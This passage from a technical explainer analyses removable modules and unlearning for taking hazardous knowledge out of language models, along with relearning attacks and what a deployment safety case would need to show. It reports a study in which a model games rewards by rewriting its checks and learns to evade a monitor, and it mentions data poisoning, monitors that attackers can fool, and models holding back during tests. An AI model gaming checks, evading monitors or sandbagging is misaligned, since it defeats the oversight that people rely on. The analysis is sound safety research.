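These experiments can show that the capability depends on the module in the current network, but not that nothing else could supply it. The remaining weights might contain a second copy of the virology facts that the later layers don't use because they learned to rely on the module. The ablated model would then fail every question, and the module would be necessary in the ordinary sense, but a little fine-tuning could teach the later layers to use the second copy.

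Sometimes another part takes over immediately, without any training. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues studied this self-repair in *The Hydra Effect* (2023), using a language model with 7 billion weights and 1,209 prompts about facts. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts. A later attention layer often then contributed more to the original answer. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the most likely word, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes together made up for about 70% of the loss.

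To detect self-repair, researchers separate two effects. The direct effect of a part is what its own output adds to the score of the right word. The total effect also includes how later parts respond when it is gone. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, define self-repair as the difference:

$$\text{self-repair}=\Delta\text{score}-\Delta\text{direct effect}$$

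If an attention head adds 0.5 to the score and deleting it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda tested several families of models on general text instead of prompts about facts, and found partial self-repair after deleting single attention heads. The amount of repair varied greatly from word to word. Some of it came from rescaling rather than backup knowledge. Before choosing a word, a transformer divides its internal numbers by their overall size. Deleting a head usually reduces that size, so the division amplifies everything that remains. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of the repair to this, which they call a rough estimate.

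Tests of an ablated model's behaviour already include the effects of immediate self-repair, because the later layers compensate before the model answers. But self-repair makes the size of a drop misleading, since a module whose deletion has little effect may have been unimportant or may have been replaced by other parts. Backups can also form without any obvious need for them. McGrath and colleagues found the Hydra effect in a model that had never trained with parts switched off at random, although such training had been a popular explanation for self-repair. In GRAM, the virology module was always on during labelled virology batches, so the core had no practice at doing virology without it, which makes a backup less likely but doesn't rule one out.

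### Zero or average output

Deleting a module sets its output to zero (zero ablation), which can be an unnatural value for a network trained with the module in place. Researchers often instead replace the output with its average over many texts (mean ablation) or with the module's output on another text (resample ablation). When Rushing and Nanda zero-ablated one attention head, the correct word's score sometimes rose even though the head had been supporting that word. They recommend avoiding zero ablation or holding the division in the final normalization step fixed.

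For GRAM, setting a module's output to zero is more natural on general text than replacing it with the module's average output. With a core robustness of 0.2 and four modules, each module was off in about 95% of general training batches, so adding its average output would give the core an unusual input. An average over virology texts could also carry information that the topic is virology. On virology text, though, the core was not trained to work without the virology module, so part of the performance drop could come from this unfamiliar condition rather than from missing knowledge. Running both kinds of ablation would give the developer some idea of how large that part is.

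In Expand-Route-Ablate, the new neurons are on for every text during training, so setting them to zero puts the network in a state it never trained in, whatever the text. Mean ablation, which replaces their outputs with the average, would show how much of the initial damage to performance on general text came from losing that average output. The core neurons in a control deletion are always on too. If the tester sets them to zero, the control may look more destructive than deleting the module only because the network never trained without them.

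### A structural measure that tracks relearning

Instead of patching activations, a researcher can measure how unlearning changes the network's sensitivity to its weights. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, do this with a measure they call Concept Fisher, or CoFi. For each weight $\theta_i$, they average the squared gradient of the loss over a collection of texts $C$:

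$$F_i(C;\theta)=\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x\in C}\left(\frac{\partial L(x;\theta)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2$$

A large value means that a small change in the weight would strongly affect predictions on those texts. They then compare the values before and after unlearning, where $\theta'$ stands for the new weights:

$$\Delta\text{CoFi}(C)=\frac{\lVert F(C;\theta)-F(C;\theta')\rVert}{\lVert F(C;\theta)\rVert}\times 100\%$$

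They calculate this change for the forget data, for related text that the model should still handle well, and for general text. The adjacency gap is the change on the forget data minus the change on related text. A positive gap means that unlearning affected the forget data more than the related text. In the 8-billion-weight model they examined most closely, RMU was the most selective of 12 methods, but it still affected both almost equally, with a change of 7.05% on the hazardous forget data and 6.04% on related text.

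Ataee and Triantafillou also fine-tuned 11 unlearned versions of this model and measured how much accuracy on the hazardous questions returned.

| Effect of the unlearning method | Change on forget data | Change on general text | Accuracy regained (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none (3 methods) | Up to 0.08% | 0.2–0.9% | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| Mostly on the target and related text (5 methods) | 6.1–7.6% | 0.2–2.2% | 5.9 to 30.2 |
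| Severe general damage (3 methods) | 2.8–14.2% | 11.4–15.3% | 0 to 1.2 |

Across the 11 models, those that changed more on forget data tended to recover more (rank correlation 0.65, p = 0.03). A large structural change was therefore, if anything, a sign that the knowledge would return. Part of the correlation probably arises because three methods had almost no effect, which left the model's accuracy intact with nothing to regain. Without the three badly damaged models, the rank correlation was 0.68, but with only eight models left, the p-value rose to 0.06.

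Ataee and Triantafillou warn that a large change in CoFi does not prove that a capability has been durably removed. It means that the network's sensitivity to its weights has changed, which could happen because the knowledge was removed, was suppressed or is now reached by a new route. Lee and colleagues found that a related gradient-based measure was poor at telling exposed models from unexposed ones, ranking such pairs correctly only 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

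TRIAGE has so far covered only post-hoc unlearning. For a removable module, the comparison with related text could show whether deleting the virology module also disturbs the rest of biology. Ataee and Triantafillou recommend the measure for picking out models that need further behavioural or relearning tests, and a developer could use it the same way for ablated models.

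## Would the result hold for a frontier model in real use?

The largest model that any of these groups trained from scratch with a removable module had 5 billion weights and was trained only to predict text. A frontier model is far larger. Before anyone uses it, its developer also trains it to follow instructions and solve problems, and often connects it to a search engine. Users then bring their own information. Each of these differences could restore a capability that ablation removed from a small model.

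### Seven sizes of GRAM

Roland and colleagues trained GRAM at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights, along with a LoRA model and a filtered model at each size. They gave larger models more text and kept the hazardous text at 1% of the general text, split equally between the four domains. The table shows five of the seven sizes.

| Weights | General text (tokens) | Text per hazardous domain (tokens) | Fine-tuning sample as a share of that text | Runs per method |
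|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 0.96 billion | 2.4 million | 22% | 3 |
| 200 million | 4.0 billion | 10 million | 5% | 3 |
| 800 million | 16.1 billion | 40 million | 1.3% | 3 |
| 2 billion | 40.3 billion | 101 million | 0.5% | 1 |
| 5 billion | 99.4 billion | 249 million | 0.2% | 1 |

As the models grew, the compute ratio on the forgotten domains fell for all three methods, while performance on general text stayed close to an ordinary model's. Roland and colleagues show the ratios only in a graph. They suspect that a small model improves on any domain mostly by learning how language works in general, which a filtered model can learn from other text. A larger ordinary model would get more of its improvement from the specialised papers, so a filtered model would fall further behind.

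The paper's accompanying blog post describes the widening gap as a gap on virology. But the models in the paper's graph kept virology, and the forgotten domains were cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp. The graph therefore doesn't show the trend for forgetting virology, though it could well be similar.

The trend is mainly good news about data filtering. The gap between GRAM and filtering is what would show whether GRAM leaves more of the capability behind as models grow, and it stayed small at every size. But each method was run only once at the two largest sizes, so a small gap that grows with size would be hard to detect. The change in how the 5-billion-weight model combined gradients probably matters less here. In a single test at 200 million weights, the same change raised GRAM's ratio on the retained domains from 0.75 to 1.11 but hardly affected its ratio on the forgotten ones.

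A falling compute ratio also doesn't mean that larger ablated models are less dangerous. The ratio compares each model with an ordinary model of the same size, but the danger depends on what the model can actually do. The largest run used roughly 10,000 times as much compute as the smallest. Even with a ratio of only 0.1 on nuclear physics, the largest ablated model would match an ordinary model of its size trained with a tenth of the compute, which is still about 1,000 times the compute of the smallest run.

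Fine-tuning restored much of the lost performance in small models but little in large ones. However, Roland and colleagues used the same half a million tokens per domain at every size, so the sample shrank about a hundredfold relative to the original training text. They expected the recovery to shrink for this reason. Anthropic says the protection becomes relatively more difficult and expensive to bypass, but the experiment didn't measure what an attacker would have to spend. To measure that, a tester would have to increase the fine-tuning data at each size until the models reached a fixed level of performance.

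### Other evidence on size

SGTM's leakage ratio also fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million weights. Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-weight model too, but it doesn't extend this trend because they used it to remove biology from Wikipedia instead of Spanish from children's stories. They call their results a proof of concept. They also cite research on data poisoning that found the number of malicious documents needed to influence a model stayed roughly constant as models grew. If a dangerous capability also takes only a fixed number of documents, a labelling error rate that is harmless in a small corpus could be serious in a very large one. Absorption might prevent this, but only if it still works at that scale.

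Glarou and Jaggi used a different method, gradient ascent during pretraining, and found that larger models gained more resistance to fine-tuning for the same loss of performance on retained text.

In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) added removable parts to much larger models after pretraining. They used mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer has many separate MLPs, called experts, and a small router chooses a few of them for each token. They copied the experts that the router chose much more often for hazardous text than for general text, and weakened the originals. They then trained the models further, updating only the copies on hazardous text, only the original experts on general text, and the router on both. Deleting the copies from Qwen3.5, a model with 35 billion weights, lowered its accuracy on WMDP's biology questions by 48 points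 and changed its score on a general knowledge test by less than 3.

This is encouraging, but it isn't a test of GRAM or SGTM at that size. The hazardous knowledge had already spread through the model, and Jin and colleagues acknowledge that some of it stayed in the original experts and in shared weights. They therefore applied a light version of RMU after the deletion, so the final scores may reflect suppression as well as removal. They compared their model with nine unlearning methods but not with a Qwen model trained without the hazardous text.

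### When a hazardous skill is mostly general skill

In the experiments with modules built in from the start, the forgotten material was mostly children's stories, Spanish, Wikipedia articles, scientific papers and Lisp code. Some of it overlaps with hazardous subjects, but none was chosen because it would enable an attack. Shilov and colleagues add that biology made up about 4% of their training text, which is probably more than the share of truly hazardous text in a real corpus.

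Some subjects are also easier than others to separate from the rest of what a model knows. Spanish has its own vocabulary, and a model can write good English without it. But breaking into computers mostly takes the skills of an ordinary programmer. Researchers call this overlap "entanglement". Roland and colleagues warn that when entanglement is strong, clean separation may be impossible with any method.

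Two hypothetical tasks each have ten steps. The model gets a general step right with probability 0.95. It gets a specialised step right with probability 0.9 with the module on and 0.6 with the module deleted.

| Task | General steps | Specialised steps | Success with the module | Success without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking into a computer | 9 | 1 | 57% | 38% |
| Growing a rare virus | 4 | 6 | 43% | 4% |

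Deletion nearly eliminates the second capability but removes only a third of the first. Moving more of the programming skill into the module would lower the 38% success rate, but it would also make the model worse at ordinary programming. Better isolation wouldn't lower the rate if a never-exposed model also gets the specialised step right 60% of the time. That model would also succeed in 38% of attempts, so the ablation has already had its full effect.

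A developer can check for this before building a module by comparing an ordinary model with a filtered one on the hazardous task itself. If the filtered model does almost as well, a module has little to remove.

Entanglement can also cause removal to reduce general performance. In GRAM's experiment with half the labels missing, a model trained on perfectly filtered text had a compute ratio of 0.92 on general text, lower than the ratios for GRAM and the imperfectly filtered model. Roland and colleagues think that learning from the hazardous papers probably helped with general text. The effect may be smaller, since the filtered models in the 800-million-weight experiment averaged 0.99.

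O'Brien and colleagues hypothesize that filtering training text works well for precise knowledge that a model can get only from a small part of that text, such as facts about particular viruses. They expect it to work less well for propensities that require no precise knowledge, such as producing toxic text or going along with harmful requests. Two other groups found that filtering out toxic or harmful text sometimes made models less robust to certain attacks. If the hypothesis is right, removable modules are better suited to virology than to, for example, writing convincing scam messages.

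### Hazardous information in the prompt

An ablated model may be able to use hazardous information that it no longer stores. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with their filtered models of 6.9 billion weights. They took 1,000 abstracts of papers on hazardous biology and had the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet write a multiple-choice question about each. An expert was meant to know the answer without the abstract, while a non-expert was meant to find the question hard without it and trivial with it.

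O'Brien and colleagues tested each model twice, without the abstracts (closed-book) and with the relevant abstract in the prompt (open-book). They summarise the filtered model's performance as nearly random on the closed-book test and close to the unfiltered model's on the open-book test, but they give the scores only in a graph. Circuit breaking prevented models from using the abstracts, but no combination of defences worked once an attacker also fine-tuned the model.

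The open-book test is easy by design, since the model only has to find an answer in a short text. It doesn't show that a filtered model could combine a hundred papers into a working plan. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that anyone who can give a model a search tool can use that tool directly, so the model adds little if the search already finds the answer. The risk is greater if the model can decide what to search for, notice that two papers contradict each other, or work out why an experiment failed. These are largely general skills, and a frontier model is far better at them than a model with 6.9 billion weights.

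The unfiltered model still did slightly better than the filtered one on the open-book test, possibly because stored knowledge helps a model understand what it reads. This suggests a further test for removable modules. If an ablated model and its never-exposed baseline do equally badly on the closed-book questions, but the ablated model scores higher when both are given the same abstracts, some knowledge may have leaked. This would count as evidence only if the two models were equally good at reading harmless papers.

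When a model succeeds with information in the prompt, it can also be hard to tell whether it learned from the prompt or the prompt only brought out what it already knew. Unwanted text often sits inside otherwise harmless documents, so it can leak into the training data unnoticed. In their paper on token filtering, Rathi and Radford recall an early language model that could produce basic French when prompted suitably, although its training data seemed to contain none.

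### Working out or relearning the missing facts

A capable enough model might work out the deleted facts itself. Suppose a task requires five missing facts, and the model can derive each one from general science with probability 0.8. It would get all five in 33% of attempts, or in 77% if better reasoning raised the probability to 0.95. A modest improvement in general reasoning could therefore undo much of the benefit of ablation without any change to the module.

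If a frontier model derived the deleted facts, the safeguard would have failed but the ablation would not, since an equally able model that had never been exposed to those facts would derive them just as well. The models in the GRAM and SGTM experiments were too small for us to estimate how often a frontier model could do this. A developer could measure it by giving the filtered and ablated models increasing amounts of time to reason, with and without a search tool, and recording how their success on the hazardous task changes. Planted facts with random answers would be useless for this test because nobody can derive them.

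A model that keeps learning after deployment raises a related problem. If it stores what it learns in its weights, a test of the ablated model applies only to the weights it had on the day of the test. If it keeps notes it can read later, the system as a whole may acquire the missing knowledge even if the weights stay the same.

Roland and colleagues answer these objections for the case where the user puts large amounts of virology into the prompt. The developer of a closed model, which people can use only through the developer's servers, could monitor prompts and intervene before the model gives dangerous instructions. Supplying millions of tokens of virology would also cost an attacker more than having the model answer from memory. They conclude that filtering, and therefore GRAM, would still be worth having.

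The second point seems right, though the cost will deter some attackers more than others. The first relies on the kind of safeguard that removable modules were meant to improve on, because the monitor is itself a classifier that an attacker can try to fool. It should be harder to fool than a classifier that looks only at questions, since a long stack of virology papers is harder to disguise than a short question about a virus. An attacker might split the material between many conversations, so the developer would have to monitor accounts as well as single prompts.

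Monitoring the prompt is less useful against a model that derives the facts from harmless information. The developer would then have to watch the model's reasoning and its answers. If the weights are public, the developer can't monitor anything.

### Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning

Roland and colleagues write that later training could strengthen or weaken the separation between GRAM's modules and the core. They did not test instruction tuning, which trains a model on examples of requests and good responses, or reinforcement learning from human feedback. O'Brien and colleagues also left out instruction tuning.

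The order of the steps probably matters. If the developer deletes the virology module before further training, any virology in the later data can only go into the remaining weights. If the deletion comes last, those weights may learn from the module during that training. For example, when reinforcement learning rewards an attempt that succeeded because the module supplied a fact about a virus, updating the remaining weights makes them more likely to produce that fact without the module.

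In the most relevant test of filtered models, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned their models on harmless Wikipedia articles, using the same settings as in their attacks with hazardous papers. The filtered models got no better at hazardous biology, while circuit breaking quickly stopped working. An ablated model that closely resembles a filtered one might be just as stable, but nobody has published this test for GRAM or SGTM. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles is also a poor substitute for full assistant training.

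Jin and colleagues did test later training on a model with removable experts. They put the experts back, fine-tuned the full model on 250 million tokens of standard training data, and deleted the experts again. The table shows accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, on which the original Qwen3.5 scored 83.2% and guessing would score about 25%.

| Method | Before the later training | After it |
|---|---|---|
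| RMU | 44.1% | 78.3% |
| Removable experts, with the final deletion | 32.4% | 42.8% |

The removable experts did much better than RMU, which supports making their deletion the last step. But the model's score still rose from about 7 points above chance to about 18. The result also doesn't show what would happen if someone fine-tuned the public version, because the experts were still present during this training and could take up hazardous knowledge.

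A developer could also keep using gradient routing during the later training. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) did this in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* to prevent reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward by cheating. They trained Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, on arithmetic puzzles that required both a solution and the code to check it. The model could cheat by rewriting the check, and a monitor detected only one way of doing so. Whenever the monitor flagged an attempt, training on that attempt updated only a removable set of neurons.

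With those neurons on, the model cheated in the detectable way in up to 38% of attempts. After Ward and colleagues deleted them, it hardly cheated, and its puzzle-solving rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before the reinforcement learning. When they penalised flagged attempts instead, the model learned a way of cheating that the monitor missed and used it about 26% of the time. These results show that routing can work in reinforcement learning even with an unreliable monitor. However, the deletion removed only the model's disposition to cheat, and the model presumably still knows how to rewrite a check.

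Before relying on a module in an assistant, a developer would have to put the ablated model and a never-exposed baseline through the same later training, then repeat the knowledge and relearning tests on both. Testing both models before this training too would show when any difference appeared. If they start out equal and the ablated model then scores higher on virology, the core may have learned from the module during that training. GRAM's four modules allow 16 combinations, and a good result for one doesn't guarantee the same for another, so the developer would have to test every combination it offers. It would also have to repeat the tests after any substantial update to the model.

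### Use in products

When Anthropic described GRAM, it had not applied the method to any of its production models and was not sure it ever would. It also had not tried GRAM in a production training pipeline. Roland and colleagues expect this to take significant effort and add complexity that developers may prefer to avoid.

Data filtering is closer to everyday practice. O'Brien and colleagues list OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic among the companies that have mentioned filtering harmful text out of their training data, but they found no company that explained precisely what it had removed and how it had measured the effect. Outside researchers therefore can't use these companies' models as baselines that were never exposed to the harmful text, even though they are the only filtered models close to frontier size.

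## What would a safety case have to show?

A developer has to decide from test results whether an ablated model is safe enough to offer to the public. In aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures can kill people, companies justify such decisions with a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) says that developers of the most advanced models should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, meaning that it poses no unacceptable risk. A safety case for an ablated model can therefore allow for some knowledge of virology remaining in the weights, as long as it shows that whatever remains poses no unacceptable risk.

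### Claims, evidence and defeaters

A safety case starts with one main claim. The developer divides it into smaller claims until each can be supported by evidence, such as a test result, and explains why the evidence supports the claim. A defeater is a finding that shows a claim is false or that the evidence doesn't support it. Suppose the claim is that a model can't answer questions about virology after part of it is deleted, and the evidence is that it scored 25% on 1,000 four-option questions, as expected from guessing. A prompt that raised the score to 70% would show that the claim is false. If the model also scored 25% on simple arithmetic in the same format, the claim might still be true, but the virology score would no longer support it.

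*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of argument. In an inability argument, the developer argues that the system couldn't cause the harm in any realistic setting, even if someone tried to make it. In a control argument, the developer accepts that the system might be able to cause harm but argues that measures around it, such as monitoring, would prevent this. A developer who deletes a module is preparing an inability argument.

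*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) shows how a developer could argue that a language model would not help with a cyber-attack. The developer starts from risk models, which describe how an attacker might use the model to do damage, derives proxy tasks that stand in for the real attack, and then specifies the test conditions. If the model fails the tasks, the developer concludes that it would also fail to help with the attack. This conclusion is unsound if the risk models leave out a route to harm, if the proxy tasks are harder than the real ones, or if the testers didn't bring out the model's full ability. A removable module helps with the last problem, because the developer can compare what is left after deletion with a baseline model that was never exposed to the hazardous material.

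Newer guidance is mostly about other risks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". The guidelines cover only this stage of training, not deployment, as The Indian Express noted in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

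OpenAI's procedure for finding defeaters, or reasons to doubt a safety case, would still suit an ablated model. Bu Shuqing (卜淑情) describes it in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. Another team member looks for flaws in the safety case, independently estimates the risk, and presents both in a dissent report, to which the training team must respond. Any of the senior reviewers can then veto the run. OpenAI also prepares a plan to pause all affected runs if a new finding, such as a security flaw, undermines the case.

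### A case for a deleted virology module

Suppose a developer has trained a frontier model with a removable virology module. Vetted laboratories will get the intact model, and the public will get the ablated one, with a search tool, through the developer's servers. The developer's main claim is that offering the ablated model to the public adds no unacceptable risk of severe harm through virology. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of 2025 defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Nobody can measure such harm in a test, so the developer also needs a hazard threshold, for example a 5% success rate on a set of proxy tasks.

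The developer has to say what "the system" includes. *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains that safety engineers begin by drawing a boundary around the parts they are responsible for and describing the conditions in which the system will operate. A boundary around only the weights file would leave out the server software that decides which customers get the virology module. Long adds that engineers usually consider harm from intended use rather than adversarial use. Here the operating conditions have to include people deliberately seeking hazardous help, since they are the reason for deleting the module.

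The main claim then rests on four smaller ones:

| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Finding that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The deployed weights lack the module | Inspection of the deployed files | A copy of the module that public users can reach |
| Under a stated budget, the ablated model recovers no more than a never-exposed baseline, within a margin | Prompting, relearning tests and probes on both models, over several training runs | A method within the budget that gets clearly more out of the ablated model |
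| The baseline is below the hazard threshold | Expert tests of complete hazardous tasks, with every aid that users will have | A baseline that succeeds by looking up or deriving what its training left out |
| The tests carry over to the deployed system | The same tests on the finished product, repeated after each update | A difference between the tested and the deployed system that raises performance |

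The two claims about the baseline fit together arithmetically. Let $p_A$ and $p_B$ be the success rates of the ablated model and the baseline on the proxy tasks, $\delta$ the margin between them, $u$ an upper bound on the baseline's rate, and $h$ the hazard threshold. The developer has to show that

$$p_A\le p_B+\delta\le u+\delta<h$$

If the baseline succeeds at most 1% of the time and the ablated model's success rate is at most 2 percentage points higher, the ablated model succeeds at most 3% of the time, which is below the 5% threshold. If each of the two bounds holds with 95% confidence, they hold together with at least 90% confidence.

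The developer should also test the ablated model directly against the threshold. Even if the model fails every task, it might still contain leaked knowledge that the tests didn't reach. A properly filtered baseline lacks that knowledge, so its failures are easier to interpret. Comparing the two models makes the ablated model's failures easier to interpret as well.

### The deployed weights lack the module

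The deletion itself is the only part of the safety case that anyone can settle by inspection. The developer knows which weights make up the module, so a program can confirm that the deployed file doesn't contain them, or that they are all zero. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file, can then confirm that the servers run the same file that the testers examined.

Inspection is less conclusive if the developer keeps the module on its servers and switches it off for public users. The safety claim then depends on the switching software, and a bug or a stolen account could give an attacker the intact model. Developers also train smaller, cheaper models to imitate a large model's answers. If the large model's virology module was on when it produced those answers, the smaller model may have learned some virology, and it has no separate module that the developer could delete.

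The published experiments show that deletion is technically easy, but none included an inspection of a deployed product. Ghosal and colleagues merely switched sinks off in the NULLs experiments, which would satisfy this claim only for a model that stays on the developer's servers.

### The ablated model recovers no more than the baseline

The developer has to state the attack budget in enough detail for someone else to repeat the attack, including the amount of forget data and computation, the number of attempts, the tools, and the range of learning rates. The claim requires only that the ablated model gain no advantage over the baseline, so it can hold even when recovery is high. With enough virology papers, for example, both models will learn virology. This could push the baseline over the hazard threshold, so the developer also has to test whether the baseline is dangerous under the same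 budget.

A single attack that recovers clearly more of the capability from the ablated model than from the baseline defeats the claim that the capability was removed, even if the two models score equally on a dozen other tests. For example, suppose probes find nothing, but after 50 steps of fine-tuning the ablated model is well ahead of the baseline and stays ahead. Unless the ablated model learns everything faster, the probes probably missed some of the capability that remained.

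Published studies come closest to meeting the safety case's requirement on relearning. GRAM and SGTM both resisted relearning about as well as filtering did. But the studies used small models, measured loss rather than success at a task, and didn't set a margin in advance for how close to filtering the results had to be. No published study has yet supplied the probing evidence for an ablated language model.

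### The baseline is below the hazard threshold

If an ablated model matches a filtered one, the deletion has removed what the model learned from the forget data, but both models may still be unsafe. Suppose the threshold is 5% of the proxy tasks and the filtered baseline completes 8%. An ablated model that matches the baseline also completes 8%, so it is too dangerous to release even though the deletion worked perfectly.

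Researchers judge removal against models trained on filtered text. That is the right standard for an experiment, but in a safety case the developer also has to show that the filtered model is safe. It may have learned virology that the filter missed, and it may derive the missing steps or look them up. Models are more likely to succeed in any of these ways as they get better at science, so a harmless filtered model with 5 billion weights is little evidence that a frontier model trained on equally well-filtered text would be harmless.

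To support the claim, testers would have to give the baseline model every aid that real users will have, including search, papers, time for long reasoning, and experts to correct its mistakes. They would also have to justify the threshold, for example by running a trial in which people without laboratory training attempt harmless stand-ins for the dangerous steps, some with the baseline model and some with only a search engine. If the people with the model did no better, the model would add little to what people can already find, at least for novices and for those steps.

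None of the studies of removable modules provides such evidence. The closest evidence comes from the open-book test by O'Brien and colleagues, in which filtered models almost matched an unfiltered one. The test was easy by design, but its result suggests a defeater.

This part of the case is also the most open to an objection in Westover's *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (2026), which argues that nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. An inability argument avoids this objection only if the model isn't capable enough to be dangerous in the relevant domain. That may be easy to show for a small filtered model, but a frontier baseline might be capable enough, and the developer would then also need a control argument.

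Westover also expects safety cases to depend on unprincipled judgements made under heavy pressure to continue. Companies would then continue dangerous work with a stamp of approval. A developer can leave less room for such judgements by fixing the threshold, budget and margin before testing. Someone still has to choose those numbers, though, and raising the threshold from 5% to 10% would reclassify the example's unsafe baseline as safe.

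### The tests carry over to the deployed system

The simplest way to support this claim is to test the finished product alongside a baseline with the same later training, search tool and memory. The developer should also list the changes that would invalidate the results, such as a new tool, another round of fine-tuning or a much longer prompt limit.

No published study supplies this evidence for GRAM or SGTM. In the closest result, from Jin and colleagues, the model regained some accuracy on hazardous biology questions after later training, even with a second deletion. A safety case that relied on the score from before that training would have been out of date.

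Long doubts that the standard methods of safety engineering will work for very capable AI systems, because applying them raises unsolved scientific problems from the start. Describing the operating conditions is one example. An engineer can list the loads and temperatures that a bridge will face, but a model that writes its own programs, searches the web and keeps notes partly creates its own conditions, so no list drawn up beforehand will be complete. Testers can still cover the most likely conditions, but a claim about the "deployed" model will be weaker than that word suggests.

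### What 300 failures can show

Several of these claims depend on a model failing tests, so the developer needs to say how much a failure is worth. If the true success rate is $p$, the chance that $n$ independent attempts all fail is $(1-p)^n$. The usual upper bound is the rate at which this chance is only 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

For 300 failures in a row, this gives an upper bound of about 1%, with 95% confidence.

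| Successes | Attempts | Upper bound with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 9.5% |
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 300 | 1.6% |
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% |

The formula assumes independent attempts. Suppose a tester tries ten tasks 30 times each, and the model can either always or never do a given task. The tester then learns no more from the 300 attempts than from one attempt at each task. If the model fails all ten tasks and they are a random sample, it might still be able to do up to 26% of such tasks. Similarly, if ablation succeeds in three separate training runs, the training procedure could still fail up to 63% of the time. This matters if the developer relies on experiments with small models to predict how the large one will turn out.

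Even a low success rate can be too high for a public service. If users made 100,000 hazardous attempts, a 0.1% success rate would mean about 100 successes. To bound the rate at one in a million by testing alone, the developer would need about three million failed attempts in a row.

The bound applies only to the elicitation methods the testers tried. If they used plain questions, and an attacker has a method that works 20% of the time, the model's 300 failures provide no information about the attacker's chances. The same is true if the model was holding back in every attempt. Testers therefore need to state the conditions along with the result: "In 300 attempts at tasks drawn at random from this set, with these prompts, 16 worked examples and a search tool, the model never succeeded. Under these conditions, its success rate is below 1% with 95% confidence."

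### One fault behind several tests

The tests complement one another because one can detect leaked knowledge that another misses. Prompting finds a capability that can still affect the output. A relearning test can find one that has been disconnected from the output. Probes may find facts that a short fine-tuning run doesn't reconnect, and patching can show whether the network still uses them.

How much protection several tests give depends on whether they fail together. Suppose some knowledge has leaked, and each of three tests has a 30% chance of missing it. If their errors are independent, all three miss it only 2.7% of the time. If there is also a 10% chance of a fault that makes all three miss the leak, the chance of missing it rises to 12.4%, and adding a fourth test subject to the same fault would lower it only to 10.7%.

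Comparisons of loss, relearning and probe accuracy all subtract the baseline's result, so if the baseline has learned virology, all three understate how much virology the ablated model retains. In the experiment with half the labels missing, the filtered models had a compute ratio of 0.85 on the hazardous domains and GRAM had 0.60. An ablated model with a ratio of 0.80 would have looked slightly better than the supposedly "never exposed" filtered models, even though it had retained far more than GRAM.

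Faulty labels can do even more damage when developers use the same labels to decide which text trains the module, which text the filter removes, and which text goes into the test set. Suppose the labels cover virology papers but miss patents and veterinary manuals. The core of the ablated model and the filtered baseline would both learn virology from the missed text, and no test question would cover it, so every comparison would come out equal.

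The developer can reduce this risk by having experts write test questions without seeing the labels, and by training a second, smaller pair of models with a stricter filter. The developer can also hide some of the planted facts in documents that the labels miss, then question the ablated model about them to measure how much it learned from unlabelled text. The baseline is reliable for these facts because the developer knows which documents contain them and can remove all of those documents.

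Outside assessors can also help, if they have enough access to replace the part that might be faulty. In November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations to assess its models alongside its own safety cases. The terms, quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, let assessors receive model checkpoints, source code and training data as each evaluation requires. Apollo Research, one of the four, will test four stated claims, including that strong tests don't elicit attempts by the model to subvert its developers. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

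The same arrangement could work for claims about a deleted module. Assessors who had only the developer's baseline and labels would repeat the developer's mistakes. If they also had access to the training data, they could sample the text that the filter let through and check it for virology themselves.

### Public weights and monitored services

A developer who publishes the weights has to rest the whole safety case on the model's inability to perform the hazardous task, because anyone can fine-tune the model in private for as long as they like. The fine-tuning budget in the safety case therefore has to match that of the best-equipped attacker the developer claims to protect against, and the baseline has to stay below the hazard threshold under that budget too. The developer also has to delete the module from the published file, because anyone with the file could turn a disabled module back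 on.

Roland and colleagues suggest that deleting dual-use modules before distribution would allow releases with "purely beneficial capabilities". Their relearning test doesn't support a claim that strong, because it simulates an attacker who has only half a million tokens per domain. It would be easier to defend the claim that the published file gives an attacker no more help than a filtered model of the same size. Whether that much help is acceptable depends on how dangerous the filtered model is and which other models are already public.

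Evidence that undermines the safety case is of little use if it turns up after the model's weights are published. If someone finds a better way to fine-tune ablated models a year later, the developer can't withdraw the copies that people have already downloaded. The safety margin has to allow for methods that don't exist yet, and no test can measure how effective those will be.

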